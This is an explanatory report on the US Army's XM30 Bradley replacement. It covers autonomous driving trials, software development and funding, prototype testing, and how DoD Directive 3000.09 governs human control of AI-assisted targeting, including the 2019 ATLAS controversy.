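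The tracked vehicle's result is the most relevant to the XM30, because DARPA compared the vehicle in size to the Army's planned optionally manned vehicles. But it is also the least informative, because in Texas the vehicle only followed routes to test its basic controls and collect data. The small vehicles did the harder task of finding their own way.

In October 2025, during RACER's last months, the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade used the vehicle at Fort Hood to carry a rocket that pulls a line of explosives across a minefield to blast a path through it. The next month, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent the small vehicles out as scouts in a mock battle at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin. Young said robots could take over scouting trips of 12 to 15 kilometres into enemy territory. DARPA says its vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in these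 final events, but gives no distances, speeds or number of attempts. Even so, the soldiers' use of the vehicles in a mock battle is better evidence of usefulness than another run on a test course.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army had less success with its own Robotic Combat Vehicle, which was supposed to scout ahead of crewed armoured vehicles and guard their flanks while operators inside those vehicles controlled it. The Army planned a light version of up to 10 tons, a medium one of 10 to 20 tons and a heavy one of 20 to 30 tons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). In 2020 the Army announced agreements for four light and four medium prototypes. It later settled on a single design and dropped the heavy version, which would have been closest to the XM30 in weight.

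Janes describes a test at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in which soldiers in a modified Bradley used touchscreens and hand controls to drive a medium prototype remotely and fire its gun. The prototypes also carried driving software, the government-owned Robotic Technology Kernel. The U.S. Army's *New autonomous technologies at Camp Grayling greatly reduce risks* describes engineers trying to add a function that lets vehicles follow one another in a convoy.

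The Army assessed off-road driving software in June 2024. One official said afterwards that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". Another called the technology "not that great" and said soldiers often had to step in. Even the programme's most optimistic leaders admitted that the Army's own software was not ready. The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned why the Army kept paying for that software when private companies were working on the same problem.

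These comments came only months after DARPA had announced its results in Texas. Both accounts can be true, because DARPA's specialist teams used small vehicles with excellent sensors and could improve the software between runs, while the Army needed something ordinary soldiers could use. For the XM30, the Army officials' view is probably the better guide to how well autonomous navigation worked in 2024, although neither side published an intervention rate.

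In May 2025 the Army decided to stop developing the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, wrote in an email that the future of the robotic software was "unknown", according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts* confirmed the cancellation with two senior defence officials.

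Officials attributed the cancellation to a search for budget savings, a price of almost $3 million per vehicle and a wish not to depend on one company. None of them blamed the driving software, so the cancellation is weak evidence that the software had failed. Dean's email also said the Army wanted to speed up the XM30.

### Newer work, mostly on lighter vehicles

Since then the Army has turned to commercial software. Its mission autonomy office says in the *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) that it will adopt what industry offers, modify it where possible and develop its own only if it must. Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* reports contracts worth $15.5 million for Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI to put self-driving systems on the Infantry Squad Vehicle, an unarmoured light truck.

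Overland grew out of the University of Washington's work for RACER. In June 2026 it won a $20 million production contract from the Marine Corps for about a dozen autonomous vehicles (Seck, 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). Its chief executive, Byron Boots, said that Army airborne units had already used its vehicles in exercises for resupply, scouting and breaching obstacles. The vehicle pictured in the announcement weighs 2,500 pounds, a little over a tonne. The contract shows that the Marine Corps thinks the vehicles are useful, but not how often a person has to step in when they are driving themselves.

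Autonomous navigation is still largely untested in cold weather, at least in public. Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, reported in early December that the Army would test supply robots at Camp Ripley, Minnesota. Snow fills ditches, covers tracks and makes different kinds of ground look alike, so the results would be useful for any vehicle that might have to fight in northern Europe.

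The project closest to the XM30 began to attract attention only in November 2026. Renk America, BAE Systems and Forterra are adding autonomous driving to the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, according to *Renk, BAE Systems, Forterra team up on autonomous US Army AMPV* (Singsit, 2026). The vehicle is a heavy tracked carrier derived from the Bradley. Renk's involvement makes sense because it makes transmissions, and a tracked vehicle's transmission steers it as well as changing gear. Any results the companies publish should be more relevant to the XM30 than results from trials with buggies.

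### Finding mines on the way

A path that is otherwise easy to drive can still be mined. In April 2026 the Army's C5ISR Center, the laboratory that works on its sensors, demonstrated software at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, for detecting explosive hazards from the ground. Lafontaine (2026) says in *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* that the team has fitted the equipment to a military vehicle, a robot dog and an eight-wheeled supply robot.

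The software detects and classifies possible explosives and puts them on a digital map that soldiers in the vehicles and the command post can see. It is meant to spare soldiers the tiring work of watching the ground for hours. Lafontaine reports that soldiers at the laboratory suggested changes and that engineers often made them the same day.

He gives no detection or false-alarm rate. Even a 95 percent detection rate may not be good enough for mines, because the chance of finding all ten mines in a lane would be only about 60 percent, assuming that each detection is independent. A false alarm is less deadly than a missed mine but could stop a whole column. The laboratory calls the equipment a proof of concept and plans to test it in other climates, with snow, sand, dust and different soils.

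Driving software could also use the detections, treating a suspected mine as a forbidden square on its grid. Lafontaine does not say that the system is connected to any vehicle's steering, or that the XM30 will carry it.

### Being seen, and having to stop

Lidar and radar both emit energy that an enemy with the right equipment may detect, a risk that civilian self-driving cars don't face. A hybrid-electric vehicle gains little from moving silently if its lidar is running.

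Ordinary and thermal cameras emit no signal that an enemy could detect. A pair of them can measure distance from the difference between their views, but the accuracy falls quickly with distance. With ordinary lenses and cameras half a metre apart, an error of one pixel in matching the views shifts the estimate by about 20 centimetres for an object 10 metres away, and by about 5 metres for one 50 metres away. A crew that switches off its lidar to stay hidden will therefore probably have to slow down or let the driver take over.

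Stopping for help is itself risky because a stationary vehicle is much easier to hit. If the vehicle needed one intervention every 2 kilometres and each halt lasted 20 seconds, it would stop five times on a 10-kilometre drive and stand still for 100 seconds in total. Where it stops matters as much as how long it stops. The software is most likely to stop the vehicle where the sensors can't detect what is ahead, often at the top of a ridge, where the vehicle stands out against the sky.

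The easiest route to drive can also be the most dangerous, because flat, open ground is easy to shoot across. A human driver will use a dip for cover without being told, but software does so only if its route planning accounts for the chance of being seen. RACER's later phase began work on this kind of tactical route planning, and Young gave the example of a vehicle that avoids showing itself on a hill crest. DARPA has not published a measure of how well it worked.

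### What carries over to the XM30

The methods for recognising grass, trees and water should carry over fairly well, since these look much the same from any vehicle. The scores for how hard or risky each kind of terrain is to cross will have to change. The XM30 will probably weigh more than three times as much as RACER's tracked vehicle. It can cross ditches and push through bushes that would stop a buggy, but it needs firmer ground and stronger bridges. It will also need its own model of how it slides, turns and brakes, and test drives to check that model.

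A driver aboard can take over at once without a radio link, correct the vehicle's position and decide whether a dark patch is mud or shadow. The XM30 could therefore use navigation software that is not reliable enough for a vehicle with nobody aboard. But the driver has to be paying attention. At 28 kilometres an hour the vehicle covers 23 metres in three seconds, and a driver who has been searching a treeline may need that long to look back, see the problem and brake. Self-driving becomes less safe as the driver spends more of the freed time looking for the enemy, which removes part of the benefit the Army wants.

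The XM30 also has to carry soldiers. RACER's vehicles were empty, so they could bounce over rocks, and a rollover would have cost DARPA money without injuring anyone on board. The same driving could injure eight people in an XM30, so its software will have to drive more gently, and probably more slowly, than RACER's did in its best trials.

The Army has said very little in public about the XM30's navigation software. It does not seem to have said who is writing it, whether any of it comes from RACER or the Robotic Technology Kernel, which sensors it will use, or how it will navigate without satellite positioning. The XM30 prototypes could supply the first real evidence, if the Army tests their self-driving and publishes how many times a person had to intervene.

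## How is the software being built, tested and paid for?

By 1 September 2026 the Army had a prototype from each of the two competing companies, but the software was lagging. In January the programme had met only a quarter to a half of its software requirements, and Congress's auditors warned in July that the rest might not be ready in time for testing. The Army has announced trials running until March 2027, but none that measures how well the vehicle recognises targets or drives itself.

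### Two companies and an unsigned decision

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army divided the programme into five phases: market research, concept design, detailed design, prototypes and production. In July 2021 it awarded digital design contracts worth about $299 million in total to five companies, including BAE Systems, the Bradley's maker. On 26 June 2023 it kept only General Dynamics Land Systems, with the Wolf, and American Rheinmetall Vehicles, with the Lynx. Their contracts, worth about $1.6 billion together, cover detailed design and prototypes.

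These are firm-fixed-price contracts, so each company receives an agreed sum and covers any overrun. This protects the Army's budget but suits hulls and engines better than AI. A company has little reason to do work its contract doesn't list, and nobody in 2023 could have listed everything recognition software might do by 2026.

The next step was Milestone B, the formal decision that moves a US weapons programme into full engineering development. The Army missed its 31 March 2025 deadline, as Minadeo reported in *XM30 milestone B decision pushed to the summer, halting IG audit* (2025). The programme office told Breaking Defense that it wanted to give the companies time for more thorough critical design reviews, in which engineers check that a design is complete enough to build. The delay also ended an outside audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, apparently by accident.

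Officials approved Milestone B at a closed meeting in June 2025, but Gen. Randy George and Dan Driscoll, then the Army's chief of staff and secretary, chose not to sign the document that would have finalized it. Breaking Defense first reported this in February 2026, in *Is the Army about to shake up its Bradley replacement, XM30?* An Army spokesman said the service would not accept a process that "locks us into a specific design".

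The same month, the Army asked industry about tracked vehicles weighing 40 to 80 tons. It raised the possibility of buying ten prototypes within the year, followed by production of up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The request did not name the XM30, but two former defence officials and an industry representative told Breaking Defense they thought it was about the XM30. The XM30's weight of about 55 tons is consistent with that. The production rate is less consistent, since the Army's later budget plans include only 108 XM30s by fiscal year 2031. John Ferrari, a retired major general, also suspected a change of plan, but said the request would put pressure on the two companies even if the Army did not act on it.

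One of the former officials said the Army worried more about the price of each production vehicle than about the cost of development. An existing vehicle, such as South Korea's Redback or the Swedish-designed CV90, might have been cheaper, but choosing one might have meant giving up the open design that the Army wants for future AI. Jim Schirmer of American Rheinmetall said no existing vehicle met all the requirements, including the one for open architecture. His company benefits from that conclusion, but he may be right about the architecture, because foreign manufacturers had no particular reason to design to a US Army standard.

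The Army did not replace either company. In March its acquisition chief, Brett Ingraham, said testing would go ahead that summer, according to Defense One's *Bradley replacement is still on track, says Army acquisitions boss* (2026).

The XM30 began on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route for prototypes and early fielding that should take no more than five years. A signed Milestone B would have moved it to the Pentagon's traditional route for large programmes, but the Army now plans to keep it on the middle tier. The Congressional Research Service calls the new arrangement "rapid prototyping", which the programme has been doing from the start. However, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Reveals First Designs of Two XM30 AI Infantry Fighting Vehicle* (2026), Army slides from May put the production phase under "rapid fielding", the part of the middle tier for equipment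 that needs little further development. "Rapid fielding" is probably the more accurate label, because production is the next phase.

Rapid fielding is poorly suited to a vehicle whose software is at most half finished. On 2 July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, criticised the wider use of the middle tier. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. GAO wants the Pentagon to require mature technologies at the start or to develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon has agreed.

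The plan could change again. George and Driscoll left Milestone B unsigned, but George retired in April 2026 and Driscoll reportedly resigned on 31 August, so neither will choose the winner. The Congressional Research Service warns that their successors may see the programme differently.

### What the money buys

Published figures for the XM30 range from $212 million to $45 billion because they cover different things. The US defence budget separates research money, which pays for design, prototypes and tests, from procurement money, which buys equipment for units.

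| Amount | What it covers | Kind of money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $299 million | Five concept designs | Research | Contracts, 2021 |
| About $1.6 billion | Detailed design and prototypes from two companies | Research | Contracts, 2023 |
| $212.3 million | Software, probably for the prototypes only | Research | Estimate, January 2026 |
| Nearly $547 million | 19 vehicles in fiscal year 2027 | Procurement | Budget request |
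| Over $1 billion | Production contract for the winner | Probably mostly procurement | Planned for April to June 2027 |
| $45 billion | The whole programme | Probably both | Estimate reported in 2023 |

The amounts overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The largest, from Defense One's *Army Picks Two Finalists to Replace Bradley* (2023), is an earlier valuation of the whole programme, and the Army has not yet committed to spending most of that money.

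Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Launches XM30 IFV Procurement with $547M to Replace Bradley* reports that the request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, is the first to include procurement money for the XM30. The request works out at almost $29 million for each of the 19 vehicles. That figure is not a reliable guide to the price of an ordinary XM30, because the first vehicles off a production line are usually the most expensive and such requests often include spare parts and tooling. Breaking Defense's *Army unveils sweeping XM30 push, $4B bet on NGC2* gives a total of 108 vehicles by fiscal year 2031.

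The 19 vehicles, which the Congressional Research Service describes as "prototype vehicles for evaluation", are separate from the prototypes now in trials. The 2023 contracts pay for the prototypes in trials with research money. The 19 would come later, from a company that the Army has yet to choose. Press accounts of the 2027 request give no research figure for the XM30, so $547 million is unlikely to be the programme's whole cost for the year.

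GAO puts the cost of software at $212.3 million in 2025 dollars, or 13 percent of the total acquisition cost. The total behind that percentage must be about:

$212.3 million / 0.13 = $1.63 billion

This is very close to the value of the two prototype contracts and far from $45 billion, so the 13 percent that goes on software is probably a share of the prototyping effort alone. It may well exclude software that the Army is buying separately, which could include much of the AI. There seems to be no public figure for the cost of target recognition or self-driving, or for collecting new images and retraining the models for as long as the vehicle is in service.

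### Two sets of software

The two companies are writing the basic vehicle software as part of their prototypes. This presumably includes what the vehicle needs to operate, such as the code that turns the turret when the gunner moves a control. The Army is separately developing what GAO calls "additive software" through the software acquisition pathway, a Pentagon purchasing route for software that needs frequent updates.

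The Army has not said publicly which set contains each of the three AI functions it promised for the first vehicles. If the recognition software is in the separate set, the Army can use the same program in whichever company's vehicle it chooses. If the software is part of a company's own fire control, the Army might have to give up the better program to get the better vehicle.

Each company is probably supplying at least some AI itself. European Security & Defence's *XM30 enters prototyping phase* (2025) mentions an AI-assisted fire control system, and American Rheinmetall Vehicles is using Anduril's software.

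The first job planned for the self-driving software is to take the XM30 from where it comes ashore or off a train to an assembly area. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean told DefenseScoop that the vehicle should be able to follow waypoints along that route, potentially with nobody aboard. Much of the journey would normally be on roads or tracks behind the front, so it is far easier than crossing unknown country at speed, which DARPA's vehicles attempted in Texas. Dean did not expect XM30s to fight without people aboard in 2029.

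### The lost development environment

The Army gave both companies a shared "DevSecOps" (development, security and operations) environment, a set of online tools for building software, testing each change automatically, checking for security flaws and releasing new versions. Programme officials told GAO that the companies used it more as their 2025 design reviews approached.

Then, between July and September 2025, the software environment "unexpectedly became unavailable". GAO gives no reason. The Army moved to a new environment and brought the companies into it in October, but they still work mainly in their own systems and are slowly moving their releases to the new one. GAO found that software development still lagged and remained at risk of not finishing in time for testing.

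The companies could keep writing code without the shared environment, but combining programs from different teams would be riskier. Suppose a recognition program gives a target's direction in degrees from the front of the hull, while the turret program reads the number as degrees from north. Each program passes its own tests, but together they point the gun the wrong way. With a shared environment, engineers can catch such a mistake within hours of making it. Without one, they may find it only when the software reaches a prototype, and by then other programs may depend on the faulty part.

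In January 2026 the programme reported that it had met 26 to 50 percent of its current software requirements. This range doesn't show which requirements remain. Displaying the fuel level and recognising tanks could each count as a single requirement, though the second is much harder.

If reaching even 50 percent took the 31 months from the June 2023 contracts to January, the remaining half would take until August 2028 at the same rate. That is probably too pessimistic, because the companies spent much of the first two years on design. But they would have to work much faster than before to complete the software for the trials in early 2027. The January figure is almost a year old, and the Army does not seem to have published a newer one.

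### Two immature technologies

GAO also reports that the Army identified 16 critical technologies for the XM30 over the past year, and that two are not mature. These are a high-voltage battery that can deliver a lot of power for its size and a starter motor generator. The companies expected to test both late in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. No results seem to be public.

Neither is an AI technology, but the AI may still be immature. GAO does not name the other 14, so target recognition and self-driving may not be among them. Even if they are, engineers usually judge maturity by whether a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and a detector could pass that test but still miss most of the vehicles in a place it had not trained on.

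The battery and generator are part of the electrical system that powers the computer running the AI. If either performs worse than planned, the Army may have to reduce the power available to some equipment, including that computer. GAO warns that identifying critical technologies late makes a redesign more likely, and in this case a redesign could change how large a recognition model the vehicle can run.

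### Replacing the AI without replacing the vehicle

The Army expects AI to improve during the XM30's life, so it has asked for a modular open systems approach (MOSA). Under MOSA, engineers divide the vehicle's electronics and software into separate parts and publish exact rules, called interfaces, for how the parts exchange information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army defines and owns the standard behind the XM30's design.

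For target recognition, the camera might supply an image, the time and the direction it was pointing. The recognition program would return a box, a type and a score for each possible target. The crew's display and the turret would use only that output, so the Army could install a better program from another company as long as the new program accepted the same images and returned its results in the same form.

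Before giving the new program to crews, the Army could test it on recorded images and then run it alongside the old one on a few vehicles, without displaying its results. Comparing the two programs' detections would show which found more real targets and which raised more false alarms, at no risk to the crew. Crews could keep using the old program until the new one had performed well enough to replace it.

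Both competing teams say they support this approach. General Dynamics Land Systems' *GDLS Completes Digital XM30 CDR* (2025) says the Wolf has used it "from inception". L3Harris (2024), which supplies mission systems for the Lynx, says the approach avoids "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. NDIA's *XM30 Ushers in New Era for Fighting Vehicles* argues that it gives smaller and newer defence companies a chance to contribute. But the winner will have a commercial reason to sell the Army its own upgrades, so its support during the competition is weak evidence that it will keep to the approach afterwards.

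Better evidence comes from GAO, which rated the approach as implemented, both when the programme started and in January 2026. But the rating covers how the programme is designing the vehicle, and no one seems to have shown publicly that a new supplier's AI can replace the old one on an XM30.

Matching interfaces also can't guarantee that new AI will work well. A program might return its results in the right form but raise 30 alerts a minute where the old one raised ten, which would overwhelm a crew of two. Its training images might have come from a different camera. A larger model might recognise more targets but need a faster computer, more electricity and better cooling, so the Army would have to replace hardware as well. The interface can also supply too little data. If it supplies one image at a time, a program that looks for movement across several images has to store them itself, and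 a program that compares thermal images with radar data can't work unless the interface supplies both.

Owning the interface doesn't give the Army the rights to everything connected to it. To retrain a model after an enemy changes how its vehicles look, the Army or another company needs the model's weights, and ideally its training images. If a contract leaves both with the original supplier, the Army can replace the model but can't easily improve it. The public descriptions of the XM30 contracts don't cover who will own the weights or images.

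GAO found that "highly detailed requirements" already define the outcome of the XM30's development, which could make it harder to adapt the vehicle as soldiers' needs change. The Army had restarted the programme in 2020 with a short wish list partly to avoid that problem. The open design may still make the software easier to change than the hull.

### The Proteus virtual turret

Proteus is a simulated version of the XM30's uncrewed turret. According to the slides that Army Recognition describes, the Army planned to use it for the first release of the separately developed software in April to June 2026. This release, called an "Initial Minimum Viable Capability" in the slides, would have just enough functions to be useful. Army Recognition says Proteus also lets the Army test how software and autonomous functions fit together before the physical prototypes are complete.

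The Army has published very little else about the virtual turret, but such a system would normally simulate the real turret on a computer. A simulated camera sends images to the recognition program, which marks a possible target. If the gunner accepts the target, the simulated turret turns towards it. Programmers can check that every message arrives in the right form and see what happens when the gunner rejects a target halfway through. They can repeat a rare fault hundreds of times without using fuel, ammunition or a firing range.

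They can also measure delays. If 0.3 seconds pass between the camera taking an image and the turret responding, a target crossing at 10 metres a second has moved 3 metres. The fire control has to allow for that movement, or the gun will point behind the target. Teams can easily overlook such a delay when each tests only its own program.

Proteus is much less useful for testing whether the software can recognise a real tank in a wood. Its images are presumably synthetic, and in the experiments with vehicles and drones, detectors trained only on synthetic images usually did worse on real ones. Proteus also can't fully reproduce dust on the lens or vibration from the tracks. Although a successful Proteus release would be good evidence that the parts can work together, it would be weak evidence that the crew can trust the alerts.

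There seems to be no public confirmation that the first release happened. When Army officials presented the slides on 13 May 2026, about halfway through the planned period, the software had not yet been released. GAO's assessment of the XM30, published just after the period ended, mentions the separate software effort but not Proteus. The Army may have released the software without announcing it, since small releases rarely make the news. A delay is also quite plausible, given the trouble with the shared development environment.

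The Army does not yet have a simulation of the whole vehicle. GAO looks for a full "digital twin", a computer model kept up to date with data from the real machine, and found that the programme had not started one or documented plans for one. Officials expected to write the requirements between July and September 2026 and to receive the twin under the production contract. It will therefore come too late to help the Army compare the Wolf with the Lynx.

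### The prototypes reach the soldiers

The first prototypes arrived slightly late. Shephard's *GDLS is "on track and on schedule"* reported that General Dynamics would hand over two Wolves on 26 July 2026 and six more by October. The company's spokesman was Geoffrey Norman, its director of US strategy and growth, who had called AI for the Bradley's replacement feasible when he was a general in 2022. General Dynamics delivered its first Wolf at the end of August, about five weeks after the July date, and American Rheinmetall delivered its first Lynx on 1 September. *Competing Bradley Fighting Vehicle Replacement Prototypes Delivered To The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reported both deliveries that day.

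A delay of a few weeks is minor by the standards of earlier attempts to replace the Bradley, none of which produced complete prototypes. It may still leave less time for testing, because the Army has not postponed its choice of vendor.

The number of prototypes is a little uncertain. The U.S. Army asked for up to 11 in its 2023 announcement, Breaking Defense reported a plan for seven from each team in 2025, and General Dynamics later told Defense Daily that it was building eight. The Army needs some of the vehicles for safety and engineering tests, so soldiers will not have all of them at once.

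The Army tested the Lynx for safety before letting soldiers use it, according to *The Lynx XM30 is making its case* (Ceder, 2026). Tegler reported that prototypes were at Aberdeen Proving Ground and Fort Hood by mid-October. The 1st Cavalry Division at Fort Hood was due to receive two platoons of XM30s by the end of the year, along with a platoon of new M1E3 Abrams tanks. Two platoons would be eight XM30s if each has four vehicles, as a Bradley platoon does. The soldiers will then take them to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the California desert, for training that runs until March 2027.

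The Army plans to choose a single vendor about three months after the desert training ends. The Congressional Research Service expects that choice in late spring or June 2027, though in March 2026 the Army had hoped to announce the winner as early as January 2027. The Army was due to request production proposals from the companies between October and December 2026, before the training ends, but it can still use the training results when it judges the proposals.

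No public account since mid-October seems to describe how the trials are going. The headline of Shephard's *AUSA 2026* (2026) says the companies "keep their cards close", which is understandable so near the decision. *General Dynamics showcases Wolf XM30, new counter-drone systems at AUSA* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that General Dynamics displayed a one-eighth-scale model of the Wolf at the October AUSA conference and promoted the vehicle's spare capacity and firepower.

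### Will the trials test the AI?

None of the announced trials is explicitly meant to measure target recognition or self-driving. The Congressional Research Service quotes a plan for soldiers to practise "shooting, moving and communicating" while the Army's test command monitors their assessments and engineers make "minor adjustments". This should help find badly placed controls and unreliable engines. Soldiers can also say whether the alerts were annoying, but they usually can't say how many targets the software missed, because the crew didn't notice those targets either.

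The programme generally holds sessions for soldiers every six months, and GAO reports that the next ones will include the turret and the crew's displays. Those sessions could help the Army decide how alerts should appear and how quickly a gunner can dismiss them. The Army also planned a limited user test, a formal trial with soldiers, during the prototype phase. It has not published its test plan, which may include the AI. Tegler reported in October that test plans had changed, so the 2023 outline may be out of date.

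The added AI software could also be late. Soldiers may then spend the winter in vehicles that can drive, shoot and communicate but have only part of the promised target recognition, or none. The Army could still choose sensibly between the two hulls, turrets and engines, but it would be choosing a vehicle with a crew of two before finding out how much the software helps that crew.

The desert training would be a good time to measure this. The training center already tracks vehicles during its mock battles, so the Army could compare each alert with the opposing force's known positions and count both missed targets and false alarms. It could also record how often drivers had to take over from the self-driving system, and repeat some exercises with the software switched off.

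They would need a lot of data to compare the two vehicles. If one system finds 90 percent of targets and the other 80 percent, they would have to test each on about 200 separate targets to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. A few afternoons on a range will not supply that many. Months of mock battles might, but the results would apply mainly to deserts.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which assesses weapons independently of the services that buy them, could provide an outside check. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle and the cancelled M10 Booker light tank, but none on the XM30. This is unsurprising because the report covers the year to September 2025, when the XM30 had no complete prototypes. In the introduction, the office says that wider use of AI makes it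 more important to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. The XM30 needs these measurements because it has a crew of two.

That report came out in March 2026, about six months after the end of the year it covers. If the office keeps that schedule, its report on the year of the desert training will come out in early 2028, months after the Army expects to choose a vendor.

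## Who decides to fire, and is that control real?

Public information about the first XM30s suggests that software will propose targets and a soldier will decide whether to shoot. The Army does not seem to have promised this outright. At a 2023 briefing reported by AFCEA, officials left room for more autonomy later. Heaton's list of AI functions covers the crew's workload but not who fires. The Popular Science article that quotes him mentions keeping people "fully in control of major decisions", but those are the journalist's words about military automation in general.

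The Army has also not said whether the recognition software will be able to turn the turret, whether a gunner could approve several targets at once, or what would change when nobody is aboard.

### Cueing, aiming and firing

Some targeting software only cues the gunner by drawing a box around a warm shape in the woods, and a person still judges the target, aims and fires. Other software also aims, as the Army's ATLAS system did at Aberdeen in 2020, so the gunner only has to accept or reject the target.

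A weapon that selects and engages targets itself fires at whatever it classifies as an enemy vehicle once the crew switches it on. Nobody has to decide to fire at each target. A soldier may be watching and able to stop it, but if that soldier is distracted, the gun still fires, whereas with the other two kinds of software it doesn't fire if the gunner is distracted.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

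The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

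Under the directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and even decide when to fire, as long as the operator controls which targets to engage. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to fire each shot. If an XM30 gunner selected a particular group of three vehicles at the edge of a wood, the software could choose when to fire at each, and the system would still be semi-autonomous. If the gunner told it to shoot any T-72 it found there, the system would be autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group.

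Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the current version nor the previous one makes clear what level is appropriate or who will determine it. Some flexibility is sensible, since a crew may have seconds to stop an incoming rocket but several minutes to study a parked truck. But the directive sets no minimum for how much time or information a gunner must have.

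Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended and that its design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

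Semi-autonomous weapons skip these reviews, and so do some defensive autonomous ones. The table applies the rules to the XM30.

| What the software does | What the soldier does | If the soldier does nothing | Category | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks a possible target | Judges, aims and fires | No shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Marks it, aims and recommends ammunition | Accepts or rejects it | No shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
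| Chooses a ground target and fires | May watch and stop it | It fires | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoots down a drone or rocket attacking the crewed vehicle | Watches and can stop it | It fires | Autonomous, supervised | No |

The defensive exception covers sudden or massed attacks and allows only equipment to be targeted. Under it, an XM30 could automatically shoot down a drone without the senior reviews, but not automatically fire at the people who launched it.

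The second row is the least certain. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. If an algorithm identifies the target and the gunner merely agrees, it is debatable which of them selected it. The Pentagon would almost certainly say the gunner did.

Even weapons that skip the senior reviews need a legal review, realistic testing and trained operators. Their displays must make clear which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. These rules apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes, so the XM30's place on the middle tier does not exempt it. The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but does not define those levels or set a maximum error rate.

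A change that turns an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one also needs the senior reviews, unless it fits one of the exceptions. This would include a software update that made the XM30 autonomous. The same rule covers a weapon with an autonomous mode, even if its crew rarely uses that mode.

### The version in force in December 2026

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with the current text on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for it, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch was more concerned about one change, which replaced "shall", a word that signals a legal obligation, with "will". In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 text as the latest.

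A bigger revision is due. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum is dated 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article published that week, treated the update as still to come. No new version seems to be public three months later, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, although the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

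The update's effect on the senior reviews is hard to predict. The memorandum criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption of AI, which might mean fewer reviews. It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it.

Outside experts disagree about how much needs to change. An analysis in Just Security argues for tighter definitions but not an overhaul. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should cover any software that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that directs weapons from elsewhere. This could matter if a command network starts sending targets to XM30s. The gunner would then be approving a target that software outside the vehicle had chosen, perhaps from images the gunner never saw.

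### The 2019 dispute over ATLAS

The Army has already had one public argument about AI and tank guns. In early 2019 it invited companies to Fort Belvoir to discuss ATLAS, which then stood for Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. According to Inside Defense, the Army asked in its notice for the ability to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand.

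To engage a target normally means to fire at it, and critics read the notice that way. Rohrlich (2019), in *US Army Developing AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*, quoted a leading AI researcher who called the project "another significant step towards lethal autonomous weapons". The wording supports that reading but doesn't prove it, because a crew could also engage targets three times faster if the software only searched and aimed.

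The Army responded within days by rewriting the request to emphasise the Pentagon's policy on human control, and it began drafting talking points, according to Tucker (2019), in *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy*. OODA Loop reported that an Army official said ATLAS was not about "putting the machine in a position to kill anybody". The Army later changed "Automated" in the name to "Aided", the word used in its video *Army Test-Drives Advanced Targeting System*. Quartz's headline, *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, suggests that its editors thought the Army had mostly just changed the labels.

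Directive 3000.09 contains no general rule that armed machines must be subject to a human veto, though OODA Loop described it that way. Citing it was therefore weaker reassurance than it may have seemed. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". As Lawfare explains, it adds a review for weapons above a certain level of autonomy, which some Pentagon leaders had mistaken for a barrier to building them.

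ATLAS's design was more reassuring. Breaking Defense reported that the system would have no physical connection to the trigger, so a recognition error could point the gun at the wrong thing but couldn't fire it. Bruce Jette, then the Army's acquisition chief, said the Army might explore less hands-on control in the future.

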